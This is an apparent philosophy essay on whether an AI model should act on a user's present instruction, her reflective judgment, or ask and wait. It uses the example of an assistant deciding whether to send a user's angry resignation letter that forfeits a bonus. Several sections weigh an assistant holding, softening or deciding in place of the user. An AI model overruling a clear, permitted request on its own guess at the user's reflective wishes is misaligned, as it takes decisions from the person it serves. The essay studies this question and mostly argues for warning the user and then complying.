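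The theory has more than one version, though, and only the simplest clearly favors sending the letter. In the version Parfit called deliberative, what counts is what a person would want at the time of acting if she knew the relevant facts, thought clearly and were free from distorting influences, which might include anger. This is close to following Maya's reflective judgment, except that it depends on what she would want tonight under those conditions, not on what she would want after a weekend in which she had changed slightly.

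Parfit later attacked theories that base reasons on desires. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, reports the objection that such theories can't explain why future reasons already have authority over us. A person who will be in agony next week unless she sees a dentist today has a reason to go, even if she doesn't care today about next week. Shemmer thinks Parfit is only partly right about our intuitions, but agrees that future reasons sometimes have authority in present deliberation. Those who hold that only current desires are fundamental can reply that nearly everyone cares now about future pain. Maya cares tonight about next month's rent, so an assistant that serves her present aims will take the rent into account. The reply works less well for someone who is indifferent to her future.

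In 2015, Brian Hedden defended a more general position called time-slice rationality. Hedden holds that what it is rational for a person to think or want at a given time depends only on her state of mind at that time. Her beliefs about her own past and future attitudes play the same role as her beliefs about other people's attitudes. Part of his motivation is that we shouldn't have to solve puzzles about personal identity, such as whether someone who splits into two people survives, before we can say what she ought to believe. On this view, Maya should defer to her morning self about the contract if that self will have read it, just as she would defer to a friend who had read it. But her morning self's greater concern for security gives her no more reason to favor security tonight than her sister's would.

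But if future selves are like other people, they may also deserve the protection other people get, and nobody may ruin a stranger's finances to relieve a bad mood. Parfit drew roughly this conclusion later in the same book, where he suggested that great imprudence is morally wrong and that we should sometimes prevent people from doing to their future selves what it would be wrong to do to others. A defender of current judgment can answer that Parfit had grave harm in mind and that a lost bonus is far less serious, but must then accept that the view no longer holds when the harm is grave enough.

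### Harman on being glad you did it

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes choosing one evening between working on a paper and going to a movie. She realized that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should work. This inference looks sound. A fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby can reason the same way. She knows that she would love the child and be glad that she had conceived, but it seems clear that she should wait.

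Predicted gladness is easy to dismiss when it would come from a drug that makes a person delighted with choices that are wrecking her life, or from misleading evidence, produced by an expedition, that the expedition was worthwhile. Harman sets these cases aside because the young mother's gladness would be reasonable and would not depend on any mistake. To draw a conclusion from that gladness about what to do now, the girl needs a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, a person should now prefer that something be true if she reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer it and that she won't be in a worse position then to judge facts or values.

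Harman argues that at thirty, the mother can admit that her life would have gone much better if she had waited, and still reasonably not wish that she had, because she loves her child. At fourteen, she has no child to love, so nothing yet makes that preference reasonable, and the worse prospects count against it. Even then, she can foresee all this accurately. Harman therefore rejects the principle, because a person can know that she will reasonably prefer something later, from a position no worse than her present one, and still have no good reason to prefer it now.

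Another of Harman's examples concerns parents deciding whether to give a deaf baby a cochlear implant. If they decide against it, they will come to love an adult whose character was shaped by deafness, and be glad they did. Harman thinks they should choose the implant anyway, but acknowledges that this is controversial. The case is a counterexample even if only a weaker claim is true, that the parents are not obliged to prefer leaving the child deaf. Readers who reject the example can still accept the argument about the teenager.

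Part of the trouble is that the girl will be glad either way. If she waits and has a son, Tommy, in her twenties, she will be glad that she waited. Predicted gladness then recommends both options, which can't be right. Harman accepts this objection but doesn't think it goes deep enough, since someone could reply that each option must at least be reasonable. But the fact that the girl would love the baby doesn't make it reasonable to conceive at fourteen.

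The argument also explains why a person's future beliefs and future desires should be treated differently. A belief is correct if it is true, and the truth about a settled matter doesn't change, so her better-informed future self is a kind of authority on what to believe. But reasonable preferences depend partly on whom she loves and what sort of person she has become, and both of these change.

That leaves the paper and the movie, where the later preference does seem to count. Harman's explanation is that gladness can be a sign that an option is best in the ways the person should care about. Similarly, someone choosing between a high-paying job with eighty-hour weeks and a lower-paying one that leaves time for family may imagine being glad she took the second, and so notice how much family already matters to her. In these cases the prediction is evidence of a reason that exists now, and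 she wouldn't need the prediction if she could see the reason directly.

Some of the attitudes Maya might have later give her a reason to act now, and others don't. If she will be relieved in the morning because the bonus is safe, her relief reflects something she wants tonight, like Harman's satisfaction with the paper. If she will be happy about the letter in a year because she has grown fond of her new colleagues, her happiness is like the mother's love and gives her no reason to resign. Her morning preference for security is harder to place. Harman argues that if someone would come to value toughness and respect for authority after joining the Army Reserves, this foreseen approval is no reason to enlist. But Maya's preference changes overnight, and if she has cared about security on every ordinary day for two years, her morning preference may only reflect what she still cares about underneath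 the anger.

Harman's argument supports the current-judgment view less than it may appear to. The fourteen-year-old may badly want a baby now, but Harman thinks she is wrong to. Harman's standard is what would be best in the ways a person should care about, and a present want can fail to meet it as easily as a future one. So the argument blocks the inference from "she'll be glad" to "she has a reason now", but a defender of the view must still appeal to Maya's authority over her own life to conclude that the letter should go out. Harman also raises, but leaves open, a stronger principle for cases where a person would reasonably be glad to have acted and reasonably regret not acting. Maya's case has that form if she would be glad to have waited and sorry to have sent the letter.

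### Mill's unsafe bridge

In chapter 5 of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagines a man about to cross a bridge that a public officer knows is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, the officer may seize him and turn him back without any real infringement of his liberty, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". If the bridge is merely risky, Mill thinks only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is good enough, so the officer should warn him and let him cross.

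Mill permits force only when the man is mistaken about a fact, the harm is certain, he already wants to avoid it, and a warning would come too late. Maya's mistake about her contract meets the first three conditions, since she wants the bonus and under the contract she is certain to forfeit it. But she is at her keyboard, so the assistant has time to tell her. If she reads the clause and repeats her instruction, she is no longer mistaken about the fact and is choosing to give up the bonus to get out.

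The assistant could hold the letter if the story were slightly different. Suppose Maya has scheduled it to be sent at nine in the morning on the understanding that her bonus is safe, and the assistant finds the clause while she is on a flight with no internet connection. Holding the letter until she lands serves the aim she has already stated. Finding a study showing that people who resign without another job are often unhappy would not justify holding it, because the study doesn't show that she is wrong about anything she was relying on.

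Mill's exceptions cause more difficulty than his rule. He excludes children, people who are delirious, and anyone in a state of excitement "incompatible with the full use of the reflecting faculty". An assistant could easily put an angry person at 11:30 at night in that last group, but if every strong feeling counted, the rule would rarely apply. Defenders of current judgment should therefore ask whether Maya can follow the explanation of the clause and say what she would be giving up. If she can, neither her anger nor how unwise her decision seems should disqualify her.

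### How far an assistant can depart from the words

Following someone's current judgment is different from taking her words literally. If Maya mistypes her manager's address, she still wants the letter to reach her manager. If she asks for a notice period of "for weeks", she means four. A workable test is whether she would say "yes, that's what I meant" if the assistant showed her the change before making it. She can answer that now, so the assistant doesn't have to forecast her later views. Correcting the address passes this test. The assistant may offer her a milder version of the paragraph about her manager's character, but quietly softening it would fail.

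The Model Spec that OpenAI reorganized on October 29, 2026 comes close to this position. It treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets. OpenAI describes faithfulness to human intent as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them" (quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026), which is broader than obedience. Memories and earlier conversations can help a model work out what somebody intends. But as Mowshowitz describes the new guidance on context, the model shouldn't overgeneralize from a user's history or let it override the details of a request. Maya's two deleted letters would be a good reason to ask her whether she is sure, but not to save a draft when she says "send it".

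The revised text, as Mowshowitz quotes it, describes two opposite errors. A model that follows instructions only literally "fails to use its capabilities where they are most needed", while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency "by substituting its own judgment". As Mowshowitz reads it, OpenAI wants the model to warn people when they are being foolish and then let them go ahead. He also complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach a model what to do when the considerations conflict.

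An assistant may be more careful with actions that can't be undone. In March, OpenAI described guidance that favored reversible approaches and few bad surprises, balanced against finishing the task quickly. An assistant could apply this by sending Maya's letter with a ten-minute recall window. The October revision let users override the principle on side effects, which Mowshowitz regrets. Someone who favors following the principal's current judgment should probably welcome the change, because Maya could then tell the assistant to skip the recall window.

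### Wants that are hasty, uninformed or at odds with a plan

The main objection is that what a person wants in the moment can be a poor guide to what she cares about. She may lack information, be in a hurry, or have forgotten a plan she made when she was calm. An assistant that obeys her then seems to put her mood ahead of her interests.

Missing information is the easiest part to deal with, because the assistant can supply it, and nobody who defends current judgment thinks it should keep quiet. Conflict with a plan has a similar remedy. Harman observes that people can hold inconsistent all-things-considered preferences when they don't realize that the two conflict, or never have both in mind together. Maya may still intend to stay until the bonus arrives, as she decided in the spring, and also want to resign tonight. Both belong to her current judgment, so the assistant isn't overruling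 her if it mentions the plan and asks which she means to keep. If she says that she has dropped it, she has revised her own plan, as she is entitled to do. (A plan that she made expressly to bind herself on nights like this one is a harder case.)

Haste is different, because Maya may know everything relevant, remember the plan, and still be acting too fast. The defender has to accept that some people will send letters they regret, after a warning, with the assistant's help. The best reply is that Maya can learn from her own mistake and perhaps ask the assistant to be stricter with her in future, whereas if the assistant wrongly blocks a letter, she may never find out what she lost, and she has to argue with her own software about her state of mind. This reply is persuasive for resignations and angry emails, but it gets weaker as the harm becomes more serious and harder to reverse, and OpenAI's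 own framework keeps some limits that no user can remove.

A further problem arises when people want the assistant to judge for them. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) studied people who treat language models as all-knowing authorities on personal questions, including whether to quit a job. In 68,000 prompts from public datasets, this use grew between 2023 and 2026 and was more common among younger users. The researchers also analyzed 140,000 prompts donated by 52 participants, who were often unaware that they used AI this way and were dissatisfied when they saw the analysis. The group was small, and the researchers' tool had just drawn attention to the habit, which may have affected how participants felt about it. Still, the finding is a problem for the view that an assistant should follow a person's current judgment, because doing what these people asked at the time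 meant taking over decisions that some of them would rather have made themselves.

"What should I do?" is usually a request for advice. If Maya asks it about resigning and the assistant reads it as permission to act, the assistant goes beyond her instruction based on a guess about what she wants. A defender of the assistant can say that authority over one's life includes the authority to delegate, so Maya may tell the assistant to decide whether she resigns, but a request for advice does not give it that authority.

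## The case for acting on what the principal would conclude on reflection

When Maya tells her assistant to send the letter, she is relying on what she knows and has thought through by 11:30. On the reflective view, her instruction is evidence, usually good evidence, of what she would want with fuller information and more thought. The assistant should serve that reflective judgment, so if it has strong reason to think the judgment differs from her instruction, it should follow the judgment.

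The view fits how people treat their own wants. They wonder whether they would still want something if they knew more, felt calmer or pictured the result more clearly, and they use the answer to correct themselves. After a quiet hour, Maya might realize that most of tonight's fury is about a colleague's promotion, and that she would be embarrassed to give up a job over it. She would then say that she had been wrong about what she wanted, which is hard to make sense of if her wants at each moment can't be mistaken.

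Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) uses a simpler case. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A only because he guesses that the diamond is in it, but his helper knows that it is in box B. If the helper hands him box A, she does what he said without helping him. A defender of current judgment can agree, and would tell Fred where the diamond is. The two views differ when nobody can tell him, or when he would need a good deal of thought, rather than one fact, to see his mistake.

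### The ideal adviser

In philosophy, this idea began as a theory of what is good for a person. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) traces how it developed. The simplest theory is that something is good for you if you desire it, but you may desire a drug without knowing what it will do in ten years. So philosophers turned to what you would desire if you were fully informed, then added more conditions. You would have to know about all the lives open to you, understand what you knew, have experienced those lives, and be good at choosing means to your ends.

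An informed version of you may have little in common with you. Shemmer's example is an uneducated laborer whose informed counterpart has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. The counterpart wants to spend the evening on a hard proof, but that has little bearing on what would be a good evening for the laborer.

Peter Railton's answer, in 1986, was to treat the informed self as an adviser and ask what it would want the actual self to want, given the actual self's situation. A fully informed Maya would not want to read her employment contract, because she already knows every clause, but she would want the actual Maya to read it tonight.

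*Peter Railton's Naturalistic Reductionism* (2016) retells Railton's own example of Lonnie, a dehydrated tourist who can drink milk or water. Water will make him feel better and milk worse, whatever he believes or wants. Lonnie can learn this by experience, and people's wants are good evidence of what is good for them largely because they learn this way. The evidence is stronger where they have had more practice. Maya has ordered coffee on a thousand mornings, so an assistant has almost no reason to second-guess her order. But she has never resigned from this job, so she has not yet learned what that would be like.

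### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Yudkowsky was writing about a superintelligent AI that would shape the future of the whole species, a much more powerful system than Maya's assistant. He proposed that its first task should be to work out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured together. The AI would act only where those extrapolated wishes agreed.

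The essay gives three rough measures of how far an extrapolation can be trusted. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. At a short distance she would readily agree once it was explained, at a medium distance she would need long education and argument, and at a long distance she would find the result incomprehensible. Spread is unpredictability, as when she has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when she won't want the banana if she gets it but will complain if she doesn't.

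The bonus clause is a short-distance matter for Maya. Her wishes show spread if her decision would depend on which friend she happened to call first, and muddle if she would resent the assistant in the morning whether or not it had sent the letter.

Yudkowsky's next example concerns values. Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but this is a rationalization of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. Yudkowsky concludes that the killing is not part of Fred's volition and calls this a medium-distance extrapolation. The correction comes from Fred's wish to be a better person, whereas in the case of the boxes it came from a fact. Maya might similarly wish to be someone who doesn't make large decisions in a temper, and her wish would give an assistant that knew of it a reason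 to hesitate.

Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life, a person shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of running other people's lives. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He makes an exception for genies. He sees little moral difference between a genie that shoots a man and one that warns him his wish is dangerous, then grants it because he told it to stop talking back.

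Maya's assistant is more like the friend. It can certainly misjudge what she would conclude, and although it may lack the human urge to meddle, a company could train a similar habit into it. A resignation letter is also far less dangerous than the genie's wish. So by the standard of the essay that made extrapolation famous among AI researchers, the assistant should send the letter once Maya has heard about the bonus and repeated her instruction.

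The essay also argues that uncertainty should weaken positive directions much faster than it weakens warnings. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's very distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. On this principle, an uncertain forecast of Maya's reflective judgment might justify a pause before her letter goes out, but it couldn't justify sending her manager a different letter she never asked for.

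### Shorter extrapolations

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a narrower target, which he called short-term preferences-on-reflection. This is what a person would want done next if she had a long time to think about it. A chess program can pick a move instantly from a quick evaluation of the position, or it can first search through millions of continuations. It chooses one move either way, but the search makes the choice better. Likewise, Christiano's assistant tries to work out what Maya would want it to do in the next ten minutes if she had thought about them for a month, not what her life should be like at sixty.

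This takes account of something that a theory of her good can miss, because Maya has preferences about how her assistant behaves as well as about her job. After a month's thought, she might conclude that resigning tonight would be foolish but still want an assistant that sends what she tells it to send. On reflection, she could then prefer that the assistant send the letter. Anyone who thinks the reflective view favors overruling people needs to show that those people would, on reflection, want to be overruled.

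Stuart Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals involve the least extrapolation. He asks what a person would judge if a prompt, such as a friend's question or an email, brought an issue to mind. His formal version assigns a number to each pair of situations she compares. The sign shows which she prefers and the size shows how strongly, so if leaving compared with staying gets +3, staying compared with leaving gets −3. The AI estimates these reactions without prompting her. Each prompt must be brief and the first in a short period, such as a week, so that the answers reflect her existing values and not the effect of prolonged persuasion.

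One-step hypotheticals raise issues a person has never considered, such as what rights a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have. Armstrong expects the answers to conflict sometimes, depending on how the question is worded. Maya might say no to "Would you give up your bonus to leave six weeks sooner?" and yes to "Would you pay to be free of him tomorrow?", although the two questions describe the same trade. When a reader asked whether such questions reveal a preference or force the person to invent one, Armstrong replied that they do a bit of both.

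| Approach | How the imagined person differs from the actual one | What she judges |
|---|---|---|
| One-step hypotheticals (Armstrong) | She has just met one new question | Whatever the question raises |
| Preferences-on-reflection (Christiano) | She has thought for a long time | What the assistant should do next |
| Ideal adviser (Railton) | She is fully informed and makes no errors of reasoning | What her actual self should want |
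| CEV (Yudkowsky) | She knows more, thinks faster, is closer to the person she wishes to be, and has matured alongside everyone else | What humanity should ask of a very powerful AI |

### Can one adviser compare very different lives?

In the 1990s, two philosophers argued that the fully informed adviser could not exist. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach unworkable. The argument starts from the premise that you can learn some things about some lives only by living them, so an adviser would somehow have to live them all to compare them.

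If she lived the lives one after another, she might come to a quiet village life with memories of forty others, and she wouldn't experience it as a villager does. If she instead forgot each life before starting the next and recovered all the memories at the end, she would have verdicts from people with different outlooks and no obvious way to combine them when they conflict.

Connie Rosati made a related argument in 1995, which Norlin (1995) reviewed. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness changes your tastes, unlike choosing between licorice and peach ice cream, because each life requires a certain kind of person to appreciate it fully. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no settled personality from which to prefer either.

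Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine. The argument also applies only to full information. If we ask instead what a person would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing, the difficulty largely goes away, and Norlin thinks Rosati might accept the result. In *Against utilitarianism*, a survey of this debate, the writer Gwern argues that the weak point of Sobel's argument is its assumption that the adviser must never make a mistake. Ordinary people compare lives roughly and sometimes wrongly, but we don't conclude that they can't compare them at all. One reader of the survey added that some pairs of lives may have no ranking, just as some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

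These replies answer the objection well enough in the case of Maya's letter. Resigning tonight and resigning in six weeks lead to similar lives, though only one includes a bonus, and a single well-informed person can compare them. The objection has more force if she asks whether to have children or join a convent. An assistant might claim to know what she would conclude about those choices after full reflection, but there may be no definite conclusion to know.

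### Too many ways to reflect

Joe Carlsmith, a lead author of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, had earlier raised a different objection in his philosophical writing. He argued that there are many ways to idealize a person, that they may lead to different values, and that it is hard to see what could make one of them correct.

Maya's imagined weekend of thought is a small example of the problem. She decided to resign in six weeks after talking to two friends who had both left the firm. If she had talked to two who stayed, she might have decided to stay. Both weekends count as careful thought, and even after a longer weekend with all four friends, her decision might depend on whom she saw last.

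Carlsmith considers three ways to choose among such procedures. One is to find a procedure that is best for everybody, whatever their values. The most promising candidate is full information, but the order in which a person learns things could change what she concludes, and a being with full information would be so unlike her that she might have no reason to trust it. Adding that she should be calm or empathetic doesn't help, because deciding that a calm hour is better than a heated one is already a judgment about values.

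Another way is to use the procedure that the person herself favors now. She may favor several, however, or she may favor a bad one, and this approach gives her no room to discover that. The remaining way is to use whatever procedure she would favor after reflecting well, which is circular. It doesn't help to require that she approve of the procedure afterwards, since successful brainwashing passes that test too. (Which influences on a person's judgment are legitimate is a large question in its own right.)

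Advocates of reflection can reply that an assistant rarely needs a single correct procedure. Suppose it can imagine ten equally sensible weekends for Maya. In five she decides to resign after the bonus arrives, in four she decides to stay, and in one she decides to leave at once and forgo the bonus. Nine of the ten count against sending the letter tonight, but only five support a resignation in six weeks. The assistant therefore has a fairly good case for urging her to wait, but none for starting to arrange her departure. Yudkowsky made a similar point about CEV in a remark quoted in the LessWrong wiki's entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Where a person's reflection could lead to several conclusions, the AI should keep acceptable options open instead of choosing for her.

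Carlsmith accepts part of this reply. He thinks almost none of his plausible idealized selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, and that this is enough to make brick-eating a mistake for him. But where those selves disagree, he thinks a person has to choose, and that by choosing she partly makes herself who she is. He would treat his hypothetical selves as advisers he may consult or ignore. If that is right, an assistant that acts on Maya's reflective judgment when her idealized selves disagree does some of this choosing for her.

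*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) raises two further doubts. People often construct a preference from their reasons and values when they need one, so there may be no finished preference for an assistant to uncover. The paper also cites a 2018 result by Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that behavior alone can't separate what a person wants from the mistakes she makes in pursuing it, even if we favor the simplest explanation. For example, Maya may want to stay but lose her temper at night, or she may want to leave but lose her nerve in the morning. Her two deleted letters fit both explanations, which have opposite implications for the letter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that assistants follow agreed standards for what a good assistant does, rather than any version of the user's preferences.

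### Values that approve of themselves

Even a flawless procedure might fail to settle what someone should value. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* explains why with the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he can foresee what he would do afterwards and hates the prospect. A machine that wants only to make paperclips would refuse a pill that made it care about people, for a similar reason. Each could think indefinitely and still approve of its own values.

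A system that makes a factual error, such as misunderstanding gravity, will tend to correct itself as it gets better at learning, because it keeps encountering evidence against its belief. No such evidence corrects the paperclip maker's goal. So more thought will reliably improve Maya's opinion of what her contract says, but it may not determine whether she should build her life around security or independence if each would look right to her once she had settled into it.

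But the assistant starts from Maya's own history and present concerns, so it doesn't matter that a very different mind would also approve of itself. The objection applies only if her own reflection could lead her to either set of values. If it could, the assistant can't use her reflective judgment to decide what to do, and what she wants now seems the natural tiebreaker. It is harder to say what an assistant should do when her values really do change over time.

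In the discussion below the Arbital article, one commenter similarly argues that AI developers needn't work out the right values in advance if they can build a system that defers to what humans would conclude on reflection. Another doubts that this solves the problem, because a system trained to predict people's considered judgments might learn a simple rule that matches them in every ordinary case, then confidently apply it in a strange case where it fails.

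### Why a hypothetical self should have any authority

Even if the assistant knew exactly what Maya would conclude after a weekend of thinking, she could still ask why the conclusion of a hypothetical version of herself should matter to her.

Rosati held that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, and that what an idealized version of her would want for her might lack that connection. In Norlin's summary, your idealized self, acting as your adviser, needs empathy to understand how your bluntness hurts your friends. If you have no empathy, you may not care that your adviser wishes you were gentler, and it isn't obvious why you should defer to that wish. Similarly, if you hate chocolate, you don't gain a reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary self who loves chocolate would like you to.

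David Enoch objected in 2005 that it is unclear why anyone who bases value on desire should idealize desires at all. Gwern's survey quotes his comparison with a watch. We check the battery because the watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and a fresh battery would be pointless. Similarly, if Maya's desires make things good for her and track nothing beyond themselves, it is hard to see what would be wrong with the desires she has.

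Fred's diamond suggests an answer for at least some cases. Fred asked for box A because he thought the diamond was there, and he was wrong. Maya is wrong about her bonus in the same way. In such cases the reflective self has authority because the actual self was already trying to get something right. Shemmer reports that Rosati makes a similar concession, that the informed standpoint can have authority if it addresses the concerns that led the person to seek a better view. Beaulieu adds in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, a thesis on Rosati's work, that a person's ideals about who to be are among the things that move her now. If so, a reflective judgment based on Maya's wish not to act in anger has a claim on her even while she is angry.

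Shemmer proposes that the wishes of your better-informed self should count only if he can justify his advice to you, or at least to someone you have good reason to trust. Being better informed isn't enough, since he might want leisure for himself and hard work for you. Requiring him to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because a benevolent person wants what is good for you, and "good for you" is what the theory was meant to explain. Advice that nobody could justify to you, even in principle, "loses its status as advice and becomes an imposition". For example, your informed self might undergo a religious conversion that the evidence permits but doesn't require. He may want you to convert too, but you have no reason to go along with it.

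This requirement makes the ideal adviser much less alarming, but Shemmer acknowledges that what an adviser could justify to you doesn't always match what we ordinarily think is good for you. He concludes that we must give up either the theory or some of our intuitions. The requirement is still useful for an assistant, because the assistant can usually test whether it has met it. It can look for a reason to wait that Maya would accept and, if it finds one, tell her. Otherwise, it has little basis for claiming to act on her own judgment.

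### Reliance and wellbeing in Anthropic's constitution

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 refers to what people would endorse on reflection mainly when discussing how much they should depend on Claude. As an example of reliance that people would endorse, Askell and colleagues describe someone who asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn to write it, so Claude can just provide it. That changes if the person has said she wants to improve her own skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in her interest. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about her having other good sources of support.

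The concern behind this is products that serve "people's short-term interest to their long-term detriment", such as media designed to hold attention. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend does them good, not because they feel compelled to. Concern for wellbeing can also affect how Claude handles an ordinary task. If a user mentions that her boss will fire her unless she fixes some code, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to say something about it.

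Askell and colleagues put limits on this concern. They describe users as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them, and count paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful. Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and shouldn't assume too much about what a user "really" wants. After voicing any disagreement, it should still do what the user asks.

These passages direct Claude to let a user's likely judgment on reflection shape how it helps her. They don't tell it to overrule her clear request about her own life because she would later change her mind. Claude may refuse some requests for other reasons, such as serious harm to other people. The boundary isn't perfectly sharp, since Anthropic asks Claude to balance autonomy against wellbeing without ranking one above the other, and admits that it is difficult to decide how much latitude to give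 users when the two conflict.

Under this guidance, Claude would probably tell Maya about the bonus, perhaps suggest waiting until morning, and send the letter if she still wanted it sent. The test of reflective endorsement would matter more over the following months. Suppose she keeps the job and has Claude write every difficult message to her manager. That reliance is fine if she only wants to save time, but if she has said she wants to learn to stand up to him, Claude could offer to help her write the next one herself.

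## The case for asking and waiting

An assistant that decides at 11:30 whether to send Maya's letter has to guess either how she will feel at breakfast or what she would decide after a weekend of careful thought that may never happen. By morning she could tell it what she wants. On the third view, the assistant shouldn't guess at a judgment that its principal can give it herself, provided the trouble of asking and waiting is tolerable. So it gives Maya its reasons for waiting and holds the letter until she replies.

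If she replies at once with "send it now", the assistant sends the letter, as it would if it followed her current judgment. A stricter version would hold the letter until morning whatever she said, on the grounds that tonight's answer comes from the same anger as tonight's instruction. That version overrules her, so it needs a stronger defense. Asking and waiting differs from the first view in what the assistant proposes and in what it does until she answers. The main argument for waiting is that information helps people choose, and mathematicians have worked out fairly exactly when that is true.

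### Free information before a decision

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who maximizes expected value can never expect to do worse by looking at free information before choosing. Pettigrew (2024) points out in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* that the logician Janina Hosiasson had proved the central result in 1931. Torsell (2024) describes her paper as a neglected forerunner of Good's in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*.

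Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates the theorem with a race between two horses, A and B. You can bet on either horse, winning $1 if it wins and losing $2 if it doesn't, or you can choose not to bet. You think the horses are equally likely to win, so either bet has an expected value of 0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $2 = −$0.50, and you should not bet. But suppose that A has a 3/4 chance of winning if it rains, B has a 3/4 chance if it is sunny, and you can check an accurate weather report first. Whichever weather it predicts, you can then make a bet with an expected value of 0.75 × $1 − 0.25 × $2 = $0.25, so checking raises your expected winnings from nothing to 25 cents.

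The proof is short. Someone who chooses now has to pick one option and stick with it whatever the evidence turns out to be. Someone who chooses later can pick the best option for each piece of evidence, and she is free to pick the same one every time. So she expects to do at least as well:

Σ p(E) × max U(f | E) ≥ max Σ p(E) × U(f | E)

Here p(E) is her credence that she will learn E, U(f | E) is the expected value of option f given E, and "max" selects the best option. The right-hand side is the expected value of her best choice now. The two sides are equal only if a single option is best whatever she learns. The theorem allows for bad luck, since a true report can still lead someone to bet on the losing horse.

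The theorem has several assumptions, and Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* gives examples of what happens when they fail. One assumption is that getting the information doesn't change the options. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry, and when the time comes to use it, he is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to check. Maya's assistant would make the same mistake if it asked her manager how he would react to her resignation, because the question would suggest to him that she was thinking of resigning.

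As with Qualified Reflection, the person must also be certain that she will conditionalize on what she learns, and here she must be certain that she will then choose the best option. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects her captor to put a worm in her brain that will make her believe the opposite of whatever she observes, and a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusions and then picks the worst option. Both have reason to avoid information. Neth shows that anyone with even a slight doubt about how she will update should turn down free information in some choices. For example, someone offered a tip by a charming stranger at the racetrack has reason not to listen if she doesn't trust herself to ignore it.

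Neth also notes, as Good found in 1974, that the argument fails when you are deciding whether someone else should get information before they choose. An assistant is often in that position. Suppose Maya's contract takes away her bonus if she resigns early, but a later amendment gives it back. If the assistant shows her only the contract, it can foresee that she will learn something true and make a worse decision. The assistant can avoid this by showing her both documents. The theorem still gives the assistant a reason to find out what Maya thinks before it acts, and gives Maya a reason to find out about her contract. But it doesn't guarantee that the assistant should expect her to choose better after a night in which she learns only some of what it knows.

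Maya may learn no new fact between midnight and eight, but the theorem can still apply to her. Skyrms shows that it holds even when nobody can say what the evidence will be, and even when a person is only going to think a subject over, provided that her present credences obey a version of the Reflection principle. If Maya's do, she can expect to decide at least as well after a night's sleep as before it.

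### Experts who doubt themselves

Reflection is too strict a test of whom to trust, because people worth deferring to are often unsure of their own judgment. At eight in the morning, Maya may be the best available judge of whether she wants her job, and still tell her assistant not to put too much weight on what she says that early.

In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call such an expert modest and show that nobody can obey Reflection toward an expert who might be modest. Their example has two possible worlds, a and b, which we can illustrate with a story. Maya wants advice from the expert, meaning whichever of two former colleagues, Ana and Ben, actually understands the firm's contracts better. She thinks each is equally likely to be the expert. In world a, the expert is Ana, who has a credence of 0.9 that she is. In world b, the expert is Ben, who has a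 credence of 0.8 that he is, and so 0.2 that Ana is.

By Reflection, if Maya supposes that the expert's credence in a is 0.9, her own should be 0.9. But the expert has that credence only in world a, so on that supposition Maya should be certain of a. The averaging rule also fails, because the expert's credence in a is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.2, which averages to 0.55, but nothing is wrong with Maya's credence of 0.5.

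Even so, she would do well to let the expert decide for her. Suppose Maya is offered a bet that pays her $10 if Ana is the expert and costs her $50 if Ben is. A mutual friend offers to let the expert decide whether she takes it, without telling her who the expert is. On her own credences the bet is worth 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $50 = −$20, so she would decline. Ana, if she is the expert, values it at 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $50 = $4 and accepts. Ben, if he is the expert, values it at 0.2 × $10 − 0.8 × $50 = −$38 and declines. Letting the expert choose is therefore worth 0.5 × $10 = $5 to Maya, while choosing for herself is worth nothing. In any other decision that depends on who the expert is, she can likewise expect the expert to choose at least as well as she would, because the expert is closer to the truth in either case. Sometimes the expert only matches her, as when the possible loss is $200 and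 both Ana and Maya would decline.

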